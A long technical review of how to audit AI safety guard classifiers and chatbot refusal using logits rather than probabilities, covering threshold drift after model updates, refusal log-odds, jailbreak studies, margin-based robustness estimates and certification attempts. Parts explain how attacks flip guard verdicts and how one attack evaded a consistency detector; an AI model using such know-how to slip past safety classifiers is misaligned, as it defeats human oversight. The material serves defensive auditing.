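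The area under the ROC curve fell from 85% to about 50%, no better than chance. Average confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. Of the classifier's errors, 72% had a confidence above 0.8. That share is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.73, because most of those errors would need a confidence barely above 0.8, so the two figures may come from different runs.

An operator who monitored average confidence could easily have missed the failure. Monitoring log-odds wouldn't have worked better because, as Sahoo and colleagues explain, the noise often reversed their sign without reducing their magnitude much. An average confidence of 0.73 also corresponds to log-odds of about 1, which is on the steep part of the sigmoid.

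The simulated change was also larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree. But in the version with random noise, each of the embedding's 896 numbers gets its own disturbance of that size. Together, these disturbances have a length of about 0.60, compared with 1 for the whole embedding, and rotate it by about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may change embeddings differently, because their simulation adds the noise before rescaling the embeddings to a length of 1.

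Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested 16 real updates to public language models. They trained linear probes on each model's internal activity, set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and reused the same probes and thresholds after the update. Ranking hardly changed, as the area under the ROC curve moved by at most 0.0058 across 18 tests on two datasets.

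The fixed thresholds still often failed. When the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A later update to the chat version instead reduced the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%.

The area under the ROC curve does not reflect such failures. If an update raises every score by 1, the order of the scores stays the same, but harmless prompts that were just below the threshold are now above it. Shire and Kim could reproduce most of the changes in the false-positive rate from the mean and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. Their estimate was within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests.

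It is less certain how often this happens in practice. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first group, which mostly replaced a base model with its chat version. In the second group, which covered later updates and training stages, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also differed in prompt format.

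The threshold was already on the log-odds, so softmax did not cause these failures. The remedy was to score stored harmless prompts with the updated model and reset the threshold. In the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target.

### Do these scores hide weakness to attack?

None of these studies used a guard's score to search for texts that fool it, so none shows that a published robustness figure is too high. Poor ranking, poor calibration and weakness to attack are separate faults. Qwen3Guard, for example, ranks texts well despite its poor calibration.

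Probability-based tests might understate the vulnerability of two guards in these studies. Na's reasoning guard is probably as confident as the classifiers on which Raina and colleagues' attacks failed, and Llama Guard 4 may be too, at least when it is wrong. An attack guided by either guard's probability might therefore have almost no signal to follow. With the reasoning guard, correcting the temperature might not be enough to make the attack work, because the guard's reasoning can also differ from run to run.

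Another of Liu and Zhao's experiments better shows how reliable extreme confidence is. They took notes that the conversations fully supported and asked the verifiers to check each one along with four extra true statements, so the right answer was still yes.

| Verifier | Median change in log-odds | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −7.7 | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama | −20.0 | 97.4% | 35.5% |
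| Gemma | −45.9 | 93.3% | 2.6% |

Qwen's verdicts hardly changed, but its log-odds fell for 98.7% of the notes, so a tester who counted only verdicts would have missed nearly all of that movement. Gemma, the verifier whose typical judgements had odds of billions to one, reversed almost all its acceptances, even though nobody had chosen the extra statements to cause errors.

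## Can a model's tendency to refuse be measured in logits?

Liu and Zhao's verifiers had to answer yes or no, so a tester could compare two logits. A chatbot that declines a request writes ordinary prose, and none of its logits stands for "refuse". Researchers can still use logits to measure how inclined it is to refuse, but the result can depend on which words they choose to count as a refusal and where in the reply they look for them.

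### Why refusal is harder to score than a verdict

Llama 3.1 picks each token of a reply from a vocabulary of about 128,000, and many of these tokens can begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "I". Some can also begin a helpful answer, as in "I can help with that". The opening also doesn't determine the rest of the reply, since a chatbot can decline and then answer anyway, or begin with something innocent and include the harmful part later.

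Many replies fall between refusing and answering. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 replies to harmful requests and classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. The sample deliberately included many replies on which automated judges disagreed, so such cases are probably less common in ordinary traffic, but any two-way measure still has to count each one as either a refusal or an answer.

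The most direct measure is to sample many replies to the same request and count the refusals. Long, Wang and colleagues warn in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) that this can be prohibitively expensive. Sampling also has a limit much like saturation. If 100 sampled replies are all refusals, the true refusal rate could plausibly be as low as 97%, so the tester knows only that the log-odds of refusal are probably above 3.5. Showing that the rate is above 99.9999% would take about three million refusals in a row, and a judge would have to score each one.

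### Log-odds at the first token

A much cheaper measure uses only the logits from which the chatbot picks its first token. The tester makes one list of tokens that typically begin a refusal and another of tokens that typically begin an answer, then computes:

refusal log-odds = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

The first sum is over the logits z_r of the refusal tokens, and the second is over the logits z_c of the compliance tokens. Because the softmax denominator cancels, the result equals the log of the ratio of the refusal tokens' total probability to the compliance tokens' total probability. With one token in each list, the formula reduces to the u − s of a guard model.

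Here is an example with invented logits:

| First token | List | Logit | exp(logit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | Refusal | 5 | 148.4 |
| "Unfortunately" | Refusal | 4 | 54.6 |
| "Sure" | Compliance | 3 | 20.1 |
| "Here" | Compliance | 2 | 7.4 |
| "I" | Neither | 8 | 2,981 |

The refusal tokens add up to 203.0 and the compliance tokens to 27.5, so the refusal log-odds are log(203.0 / 27.5), or 2.0. This gives refusal 88% of the two lists' combined probability. If these are the only five tokens with any real chance, however, the two lists together have just 7% of the total probability, and "I" has the other 93%. Adding "I" to the refusal list would raise the log-odds to 4.8, and adding it to the compliance list would lower them to −2.7. Long and colleagues cite the difficulty of choosing which words to include as a reason not to use refusal words at all.

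### How much does the first token reveal?

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, rely on the first token but don't need word lists. They take a harmful request that a chatbot refused and a rewritten version that it answered, and look for the smallest change to the chatbot's internal activity that restores the refusal. They guide the search with the KL divergence between the first-token probabilities for the two prompts, which measures how far one distribution is from the other. They count the refusal as restored when the most likely first token matches that of the original refusal.

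Kumar and Ahuja defend this shortcut mainly by arguing that the refusal and the harmful answer rarely start with the same word. The first words matched in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma 2 (5.5%). The matches came mostly from a few ways of rewriting the request, so they argue that a tester can largely predict where the shortcut will fail.

A rewritten request often asks for a different style or format, which can change the first word of the reply whether or not the chatbot refuses. A change in the first word therefore doesn't show that this word indicates a refusal.

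They also checked full replies for a random sample of 50 pairs on Llama. They made 20 changes to the model's internal activity, then used the HarmBench classifier to judge the replies. Their method restored refusals more often than two earlier methods wherever in the network they applied it. The first token had given the same ranking, which supports using it to compare methods, but not to decide whether a particular reply is a refusal.

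Kumar and Ahuja describe two kinds of failure. In one, the chatbot opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. In the other, the harmful part came in the middle of a longer reply that began harmlessly. Both replies began with the same token as the original refusal, so judging by that token alone, nothing needed restoring. Computing its probability more precisely wouldn't have helped, because the evidence of failure came later in the reply.

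### Following the margin for several tokens

Park and colleagues continue the measurement as the chatbot writes. They start from 26 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "Sorry", and 21 compliance phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". At each token, they average the ten highest logits in each list and subtract:

S = average compliance logit − average refusal logit

A positive value indicates a tendency towards compliance, so the sign is the reverse of that of the refusal log-odds above. The measure compares averages over two word lists, so it differs from a classifier's margin, which compares the two leading classes.

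Averaging logits gives likely and unlikely tokens the same weight. In the example above, S is −2 for the four listed tokens. If the logit of "Unfortunately" fell from 4 to −6, S would rise to +3, suggesting that the model was more likely to comply than refuse. But the refusal log-odds would fall only from 2.0 to 1.7, because "Sorry" would still be more likely than either compliance token. Using only the ten highest logits in a list of about 50 tokens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

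The method also splits phrases into tokens and ignores their order. "I" and "help" count towards refusal because they occur in "I can't help", even when the chatbot is writing "I can help".

Park and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against three known attack methods, using 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack. Llama Guard 3 classified 285 of the 720 replies as harmful. The table shows how well each measure separated the harmful replies from the rest, as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the average over the 12 combinations.

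| Measure | All replies pooled | Average within combinations |
|---|---|---|
| S before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average S, first three tokens | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| Average S, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Average S, whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| How soon S first favours refusal | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Keyword check | 0.748 | 0.702 |

The first row is effectively the first-token measure, because a model generates its first token from the logits at the end of the prompt. In the pooled figures, waiting for five tokens raises the area from 0.680 to 0.771, but within a single model and attack the average gain is only 0.012. Pooling can raise the area when a measure distinguishes between models or attacks, since some of them produce both higher values of S and more harmful replies. An auditor studying one chatbot can therefore expect the extra tokens to help less than they do in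 the pooled figures.

The results also vary widely between combinations of model and attack. The five-token average scored 0.964 for Llama under one attack, although only five attempts succeeded, and 0.520 for Qwen under another. Park and colleagues oriented each combination's figure so that higher always means better separation, which may hide cases where S pointed in the wrong direction.

Their central claim is that attacks with similar success rates can affect the logits differently. To compare models, they rescale S so that 0 is the average for all harmful requests under an attack and 1 is the average for harmless requests in the same format. They do this for S before the reply and for its average during the reply, which places each combination of model and attack on a two-dimensional map. One attack succeeded 55.0% of the time on Llama and 58.3% on Qwen, but the two models were 0.57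 apart on the map.

That distance is hard to interpret because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 1.03, and sampling noise alone would keep two points from coinciding. Qwen's position was also not reliably different from zero. The clearest contrast was between Llama under this attack and Mistral under another, which were 1.01 apart, with success rates of 55.0% and 56.7%.

### Where is the threshold?

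Unlike log-odds of 0 for a guard at its default threshold, an S of 0 doesn't mark the point where a decision changes. The average of S over the reply was positive for 92.3% of harmful replies, but also for 49.7% of harmless ones. Labelling replies harmful when that average is positive and harmless otherwise would be right about 67% of the time, compared with 60% for labelling every reply harmless.

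Park and colleagues recomputed S for 60 replies from Llama with five versions of the word lists, the shortest containing only five entries. The area under the ROC curve for S averaged over the whole reply stayed between 0.964 and 0.989. But adding compliance words moved the mean of S from −1.44 to +0.52, which changed its sign from indicating refusal to indicating compliance for the same replies.

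They call this a sanity check because the 60 cases include few successful attacks. The published areas under the curve are consistent with five successes and 55 failures, which give only 275 pairs to rank. The biggest difference from the original list, 0.018, would then amount to five pairs. The check suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on one word, but it covers only one model, the one for which S worked best.

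Another of their experiments makes it hard to read a negative S as a refusal. They tested a rule that replaces a reply with a standard refusal unless S turns negative within the first five tokens. The rule cut the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. It never interrupted the answer to a plainly worded harmless question, so S must have turned negative early in every one of those answers. It did interrupt replies to 46% of harmless requests written in the format of an attack.

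Park and colleagues also compared S with a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. For Llama, the two were strongly correlated at the start of a reply, at about 0.7 to 0.8 in absolute value. For Qwen, the correlation had the wrong sign under two of the three attacks, perhaps because a fixed English word list does not suit every model.

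The measure needs either the full set of logits or access to the listed tokens. Some commercial services show only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. When Park and colleagues simulated a service that shows the top 20, only about 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens were visible. The sign of S matched the true sign 52% to 58% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Asking the model to choose

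Long and colleagues asked the model directly whether it would comply or refuse, instead of searching its reply for signs of refusal. Their prompt contains the user's request and tells the model to answer with one digit for "comply" or another for "refuse". They convert the logits of the two digits to probabilities, then repeat the question with the digits swapped and average the results to reduce the effect of any bias toward one digit. This gives a two-class output like a guard model's, with a natural threshold at 0.5.

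But the model may not do what it predicts. Long and colleagues warn that nobody has validated the method as a measure of the model's internal preferences or its probability of refusing. They checked it on older LLaVA-1.5 models, which read images as well as text, and found that the digit choices closely matched the written replies when no defence was in place. With defences added, the models refused more often when choosing a digit than when writing a reply. Across the defences, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates on harmful requests was 0.59, rising to 0.64 when the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.7.

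The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. The question is whether the model should respond, considering only ethics and law, which is slightly different from whether it would. Keyword scoring may also contribute, because it can miss refusals.

Long and colleagues rate defences partly by how much they raise the average refusal probability, so saturation can also hide part of a defence's effect. Raising a request's refusal probability from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as a gain of 0.2, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as a gain of only 0.009, although the second change is larger in log-odds.

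### Logit difference or probability?

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have debated a similar choice of scale. In activation patching, one of their standard methods, they run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy the activity of one internal component from the first run into the second, and measure how the output changes. The size of the change indicates how much that component matters.

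Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of scale could affect which components seemed important. They gave the small language model GPT-2 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". They tested whether patching would find two attention heads (components that move information between words) that earlier research had found to make the correct name less likely.

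In the second prompt, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", so that "John" became the right answer. The probability of "Mary" was then only 0.03 on average, so patching in a head that works against "Mary" couldn't lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which put the cut-off at −0.027. Using probability, they missed one of the two heads, which scored −0.022, but they found both using the difference between the two names' logits.

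Replacing all the names with unrelated ones lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Both heads then showed up in the logit difference but not in the probability. The same limit would apply to refusal. If a chatbot refuses a request with a probability of 0.9995, no component can raise that probability by more than 0.0005, however large its effect on the logits.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. A language model's components add their contributions to produce the logits, so a component's effect on the logit difference depends less on the other components than its effect on a probability does. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking the difference also cancels anything that raises both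 answers' logits equally, such as a component that favours names in general.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can improve just because the wrong answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a change that damages the model indiscriminately can look like progress towards the right answer. Suppose a chatbot about to comply has a logit of 8 for "Sure" and 2 for "Sorry", giving refusal log-odds of −6. If a change damages the chatbot and both logits drop to 1, the log-odds rise to 0, which looks like a large step towards refusing even though the chatbot may now be writing nonsense. The full-vocabulary probabilities would reveal the problem, since neither word would be likely any more.

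*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses both logits and probabilities to study how models answer multiple-choice questions. Logits show when a component lowers an answer's score, which is hard to see in probabilities once the answer's probability is near 0. Probabilities show how an answer compares with the whole vocabulary and whether a rise in its logit is specific to that answer or common to all tokens. They are also easier to compare between models whose logits have different scales.

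None of these three papers tested refusal, but Park and colleagues provide some evidence that the difference between the logits of a refusal list and a compliance list measures it better than either list alone. The average logits of the two lists had a correlation of 0.98. In tests on 11 of the 12 combinations, the difference over the whole reply separated harmful replies from the rest with an area under the curve of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal list alone and 0.518 for the compliance list alone.

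This doesn't show that logits work better than probabilities. For a single token and fixed lists, the refusal log-odds and the corresponding two-list probability rank replies in the same order in exact arithmetic. Averages over several tokens can rank them differently, but in the one comparison Park and colleagues report, on 60 replies from Llama, the logit difference separated the replies no better than the log probability of the compliance words alone, with an area of 0.932 for both.

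## How should a safety audit use logits?

Logits avoid softmax saturation, but their scale can differ between guards. A shift of 5 in log-odds may take one guard most of the way to a different verdict and another only a small part of the way, so an audit that reported only logits would still be misleading. Audits also have to compare each shift with the guard's distance from its threshold, and treat actual changes of verdict as the main result.

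### Multiplying the logits by ten

The simple classifier from the earlier example has 1,000 features, and its absolute weights add up to 100. If an input has log-odds of −4, changing every feature by 0.04 can be just enough to flip the decision.

Multiplying both logits by ten changes the input's log-odds to −40 and the sum of the absolute weights to 1,000, so a flip still takes a change of 0.04 per feature. But a change of 0.03 per feature now shifts the log-odds by 30 instead of 3, and leaves them 10 short of a flip instead of 1. A tester who reports the average shift would therefore call the new classifier ten times as sensitive, while one who reports the log-odds remaining after the attack would call it ten times as safe.

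As with a change of temperature, a threshold other than 0.5 has to move with the logits. A threshold of 0.7 would become 0.9998.

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one image classifier's margins can be ten times larger than another's on the same dataset. To add comparable amounts of noise to different models' logits, the paper measures the noise relative to each model's median margin.

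Ranking classifiers by the raw gap between their logits can put the less robust one first. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary networks for handwritten digits with networks trained on adversarial examples. Adversarial training made the gap smaller but the networks much harder to fool, because the logits also became much less sensitive to the pixels, which more than made up for the smaller gap.

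### From a margin to a distance

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the logit margin, which is a difference between outputs, from the distance to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest input change that reaches it. The two quantities are related by a short calculation.

Write m for the margin of an input and g₁, g₂, ... for its gradient, the rate at which the margin changes with each input feature. For a small change δ, the new margin is approximately

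m + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + ...

If no feature may change by more than ε, the worst change moves each one by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient components. It reaches zero when

ε = m / (|g₁| + |g₂| + ...)

For the simple classifier, this gives 4/100 = 0.04 before the multiplication and 40/1,000 = 0.04 after it, so the scale cancels. If the tester limits the Euclidean size of the change instead, the denominator is the Euclidean length of the gradient. *DeepFool* (2015) uses that version, which is exact for a linear classifier.

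The same formula would give a terrible estimate with probabilities. At log-odds of 20, the probability is 0.5 above the boundary, but its gradient is only 0.000000002 times that of the log-odds, so the estimated distance is about 12 million times larger than with log-odds. Log-odds work better if they change fairly evenly as the input changes. The algebra alone doesn't guarantee this, but Carlini and Wagner observed it along straight lines between images.

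### Why the estimate is only local

Shafahi and colleagues tested the formula by predicting how many images would survive an attack and then running the attack. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 of its range for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Predicted to survive | Survived, cross-entropy attack | Survived, logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
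| MNIST, adversarially trained | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

The prediction was good for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 39 points too low for the MNIST one. Shafahi and colleagues call the MNIST prediction a good ballpark figure, which overstates its accuracy. The perturbation limit on MNIST was nearly ten times larger, so the gradient could change more as the image moved away from the original. The formula also assumes that every pixel can get lighter or darker, but most pixels in a digit image are already black.

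The estimate can also be too optimistic, because a masked gradient makes the denominator too small and the distance look too large. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made this objection to CLEVER, a method that uses gradients sampled near an input to estimate how large a change to that input the classifier can withstand. CLEVER aims to estimate a lower bound on that size, but Goodfellow points out that the estimate itself may not be a lower bound.

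*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that saturation of the output can't affect CLEVER, because the score is computed from the logits, and that random sampling probably escapes small flat regions. For defences that round the input and so have no useful derivative, the paper substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did. Using logits would not have been enough for these defences, so it removes only one source of error from the estimate.

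Shafahi and colleagues' results may include such an error. They found that penalising large logits while adding random noise to the training images raised the estimated distance, and one MNIST network trained this way kept 72% accuracy under a 40-step attack. But when Mosbach and colleagues searched more thoroughly on a network trained with the same penalty, nearly all of its apparent robustness disappeared. The two networks were not identical, but a larger estimated distance still needs checking with a stronger attack.

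The formula is less informative for text because it can point to a change that no real word produces. A guard turns each word into a list of numbers, and a tester can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers. But the formula might put the boundary at a distance of 0.5 when the nearest real replacement word is 1.2 away, in a different direction. A tester learns more by counting edits and measuring the log-odds after each one.

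### An audit in seven steps

An auditor with full access to a guard could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the model version, the instructions, the calibration and the threshold before testing begins.
2. Save the logits of both verdict tokens, or both log-probabilities, before any rounding for display or storage.
3. Report how many scores are saturated, separately for right and wrong verdicts.
4. Run the usual score-guided attack. Repeat it with the same texts and the same limit on edits, using the difference between the verdict logits as the objective, and again with a corrected temperature.
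5. Run a search that uses only verdicts, and try texts that fooled other guards.
6. Put every altered text through the deployed system, check that it is still harmful, and count the flips at the deployed threshold.
7. For the texts that didn't flip, report the margin before and after the attack and the fraction lost.

Step 1 matters because calibration can change decisions. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) studied credit-risk models that were about equally accurate but disagreed about some applicants, and found that recalibrating already well-calibrated models could make them disagree more. A developer could therefore pick a calibration method that changes particular decisions while the overall figures still pass an audit. Temperature scaling leaves decisions at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged, but methods that also shift the scores can change them.

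In step 2, the precision of the saved logits depends on the format the guard computes them in as well as the format the auditor saves them in. For values between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 0.125. If the last layer runs in bfloat16, saving its output in 32-bit precision doesn't recover the lost digits.

Two log-odds limits are useful for step 3. Above 6.2, p(unsafe) rounds to 1 in bfloat16, and above 16.6, 32-bit software loses part of the gradient. The auditor should report the share of texts beyond each limit in either direction, since an average can look normal even when a minority of texts are saturated.

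Step 4 uses the plain logit difference because the usual losses for attacking image classifiers work poorly on a guard. DLR, as defined in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), needs at least three classes, and MIFPE doesn't show progress until the verdict flips. The corrected temperature is for attack software that accepts only probabilities, where it removed most of the false robustness in Raina and colleagues' tests. An auditor should keep the flips from every run, because a flip found by one search still counts if a weaker search misses it.

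Step 5 checks for failures that logits can't fix, such as preprocessing in the guard that blocks the gradient. If the verdict-only search flips texts that the score-guided searches missed, those searches were not reliable.

The fraction of the margin lost in step 7 is

(x₀ − x₁) / (x₀ − c)

where x₀ and x₁ are the log-odds before and after the attack on a text that the guard should block, and c is the log-odds of the threshold. It is 0 if the score didn't fall and reaches 1 at the threshold. Rescaling the logits and moving the threshold to match multiplies the top and bottom by the same number, so the fraction stays the same.

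The fraction of margin lost can exaggerate small shifts. If a text starts 0.1 above the threshold in log-odds, a shift of 0.05 counts as a 50% loss, so the auditor should also report starting margins. The fraction also depends on log-odds being a sensible scale. A developer could replace the log-odds with their cube without changing any decision at a probability threshold of 0.5, but a text that had lost 60% of its margin would then have lost 94%.

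### Two guards with the same attack success rate

In this invented example, two guards each block the same 200 harmful texts at a threshold of 0.5. An auditor searches for ways to flip each verdict by changing up to ten words in the text, and succeeds on 20 texts for each guard.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Typical surviving text, log-odds before | 30 | 6 |
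| The same text, log-odds after | 9 | 4.5 |
| Drop in probability | 0.0001 | 0.0085 |
| Fraction of the margin lost | 70% | 25% |
| Word changes needed for a flip, at the same rate | 14 | 40 |

Ten word changes removed 70% of guard A's starting log-odds, compared with 25% of guard B's. Guard A looks better on two other measures, since its probability hardly moved and it has twice as much log-odds left as guard B. Multiplying guard B's logits by five would give it log-odds of 30 before the attack and 22.5 after, which is still a 25% loss.

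The last row is a forecast, which the auditor can test by allowing 15 and then 20 word changes. If guard A's attack success rate jumps while guard B's stays near 10%, the margins were a useful early warning. If guard A's log-odds level off at 8, the warning was false. Either way, the report should lead with the two 10% rates, because they measure what the attack achieved.

### How well do margins predict flips?

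The best evidence that margins contain such warnings comes from image classifiers. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested 32 adversarially trained networks. For each test image, they recorded the logit margin and used an attack to estimate the smallest change that would flip the prediction. They then compared how the two measures ranked the images, using the Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs of images both measures put in the same order.

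For 30 of the networks, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85, and ranking by margin put roughly 84% to 93% of pairs in the right order. The margin was also a good predictor of which images an attack could flip within the usual limit of 8/255, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 to 0.98.

The other two networks had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. The network with the 0.28 correlation came from Ding's team, whose networks had already been hard for attacks that push towards a single wrong class. Its margins ordered only about 64% of pairs correctly. Robust accuracy didn't predict which networks would have informative margins, so an auditor has to check each network.

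These results may not carry over to guards. Ngnawé and colleagues chose adversarially trained networks because nearly every image is close to an ordinary network's decision boundary, so there is little difference in distance to rank. Most guards have had no comparable training, and this study did not include distance measurements for text. An auditor could still use the margin to choose which texts to attack first, since a poor ranking would waste effort but not make the result wrong.

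An audit can also make small changes to an input and check whether the verdict stays the same, as paraphrase tests of guards do. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, October 2026) examines whether this adds anything to the original score. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, slight noise and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the label stayed the same with how little the confidence changed.

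The table shows how well different scores separated correct predictions from errors on unaltered images, averaged over 48 runs with convolutional networks.

| Score | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.876 |
| Logit margin | 0.874 |
| Consistency score | 0.819 |
| Largest logit | 0.804 |
| Label stability alone | 0.700 |

The consistency score did worse than softmax confidence and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The margin did no better than softmax confidence either. With only two verdicts, the margin and softmax confidence would rank texts identically except for ties. The largest logit alone did much worse because it ignores the competing classes.

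Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality, under which a label can flip only if the winning logit and a rival logit together move by at least the margin. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves a simpler version, in which the prediction can't change if every logit moves by less than half the margin. A flip therefore depends on the margin, which the original score already contains, and on how far the logits move. Among images with similar margins, how far the logits moved predicted errors hardly better than chance, at 0.515.

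In an audit, a large shift in log-odds may be evidence that an attacker could reverse the original verdict, but it isn't evidence that the verdict was wrong. Kalita and Singh's test used unaltered images, so it doesn't measure whether an attacker could reverse a verdict.

Consistency did help when confidence was already distorted. After a PGD attack with a limit of 2/255, it separated attacked from unaltered images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. At 8/255, the areas were 0.73 for consistency and 0.02 for softmax confidence. The softmax areas were below 0.5 because the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the unaltered ones.

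An attacker who knows about the check can evade it. When Kalita and Singh designed the attack to also keep its result stable under the six changes, detection at 4/255 fell to 0.09. But the attack changed only 6% of predictions, compared with 98% without that extra aim. They tried only one such attack, so a better one might evade the check and still change many predictions.

### Guarantees on the logit side of the sigmoid

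Attacks can show that a guard fails, but they can't prove that it never will. Some researchers have instead tried to prove guarantees, using logits because a classifier's final layer is linear before the sigmoid.

Kalita and Singh turn their inequality into a cheap statistical guarantee. Adapted to a guard and a 5% error level, the procedure would be:

1. Take 1,000 texts from ordinary traffic, without labels, and paraphrase each in a fixed set of ways.
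2. Record the largest change in log-odds for each text, and sort these changes from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 951st as the limit.
4. Certify a new text if its margin is above the limit.

If the new text comes from the same traffic, the chance that it is certified and one of these paraphrases still flips its classification is at most 5%. Rescaling the logits has no effect here either, because it multiplies the margins and the limit by the same factor.

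On images, the guarantee held in all 84 runs. The method certified 23.2% of images on average, from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on an easier dataset. Because the guarantee allows a 5% chance of a flip over all images and so few were certified, about a fifth of the certified images could flip without violating it, though about 0.1% actually did. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes that an attacker chooses, since those don't resemble the changes used to set the limit.

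In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues attempted a stricter proof for guards. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 10,000 toxic texts through each. For every text, they recorded the last internal representation, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes the log-odds. They then drew a box around these representations and checked whether every point inside it would score above the threshold.

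The sigmoid always rises, so it is enough to find the lowest log-odds in the box and compare them with the log-odds of the threshold. For a weighted sum, the lowest value is at a corner:

lowest log-odds = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of the i-th number, lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's lower and upper bounds for that number, and b is a constant. Suppose there are two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is 0. Two toxic texts are at (1, 0) and (3, 4), and both have log-odds of 2. The box around them has a corner at (1, 4), where the log-odds are −2. The proof fails because of that corner, even if no real text has that representation.

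None of the boxes passed, whether Kezins and colleagues used one large box per classifier or several smaller ones. They checked whether empty corners of the boxes were to blame and found that some of the original toxic texts already scored below the thresholds. The lowest scores were between 0.002 and 0.070, and the thresholds were between 0.13 and 0.80. These errors are enough to explain why the single boxes failed, because each one contains all 10,000 texts by construction and one misclassified text makes the proof fail. Running the classifier on the texts would have revealed the same errors.

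They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the representations and calculated what share of each distribution would score above the threshold. The last column shows what share of a separate sample of 100 harmful texts the classifier caught.

| Classifier | Threshold | Calculated share | Actual share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% |

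Kezins and colleagues call the calculated shares probabilistic certificates, but the shares depend on how well the bell curves fit. The gaps for Llama and BERT suggest that the curves fit badly, unless the small sample was unusual. For BERT, which used a single Gaussian, the calculation assumes that the log-odds of toxic texts follow a bell curve with the observed mean and spread. An auditor who has the log-odds can instead count how many are above the threshold.

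BERT's calculated share rose to 100% when the threshold dropped from 0.48 to 0.13. In log-odds, the threshold moved from −0.08 to −1.90, so the fitted curve must have had a standard deviation below about 0.75. Most of the toxic texts were close to the threshold, on the steep part of the sigmoid, so saturation wasn't the problem. Using logits made the calculation easier but didn't show anything that couldn't be seen in the probabilities.

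The proofs cover only the final layer, so they can't rule out that a small edit to a toxic text moves its representation out of the box. Kezins and colleagues say it remains an open problem to define a useful neighbourhood of a text, the way a limit on pixel changes defines one for an image.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that for some policies, no guard can separate all allowed outputs from all forbidden ones when the outputs are unrestricted. A guard can still be sound, meaning it never passes a forbidden output, but a guard that blocks everything is also sound. Under the paper's assumptions, every sound guard blocks infinitely many allowed outputs. Limiting the length of outputs makes an exact guard possible in principle. If a guard is claimed to guarantee safety, an auditor should therefore ask how many allowed outputs it blocks.

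### Who can measure what?

Most of the seven steps need scores, which many services don't return. Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. If these include both verdict tokens, subtracting one log-probability from the other gives the exact log-odds. If the less likely verdict token is missing, the tester learns only that the log-odds exceed some value, as in Liu and Zhao's audit.

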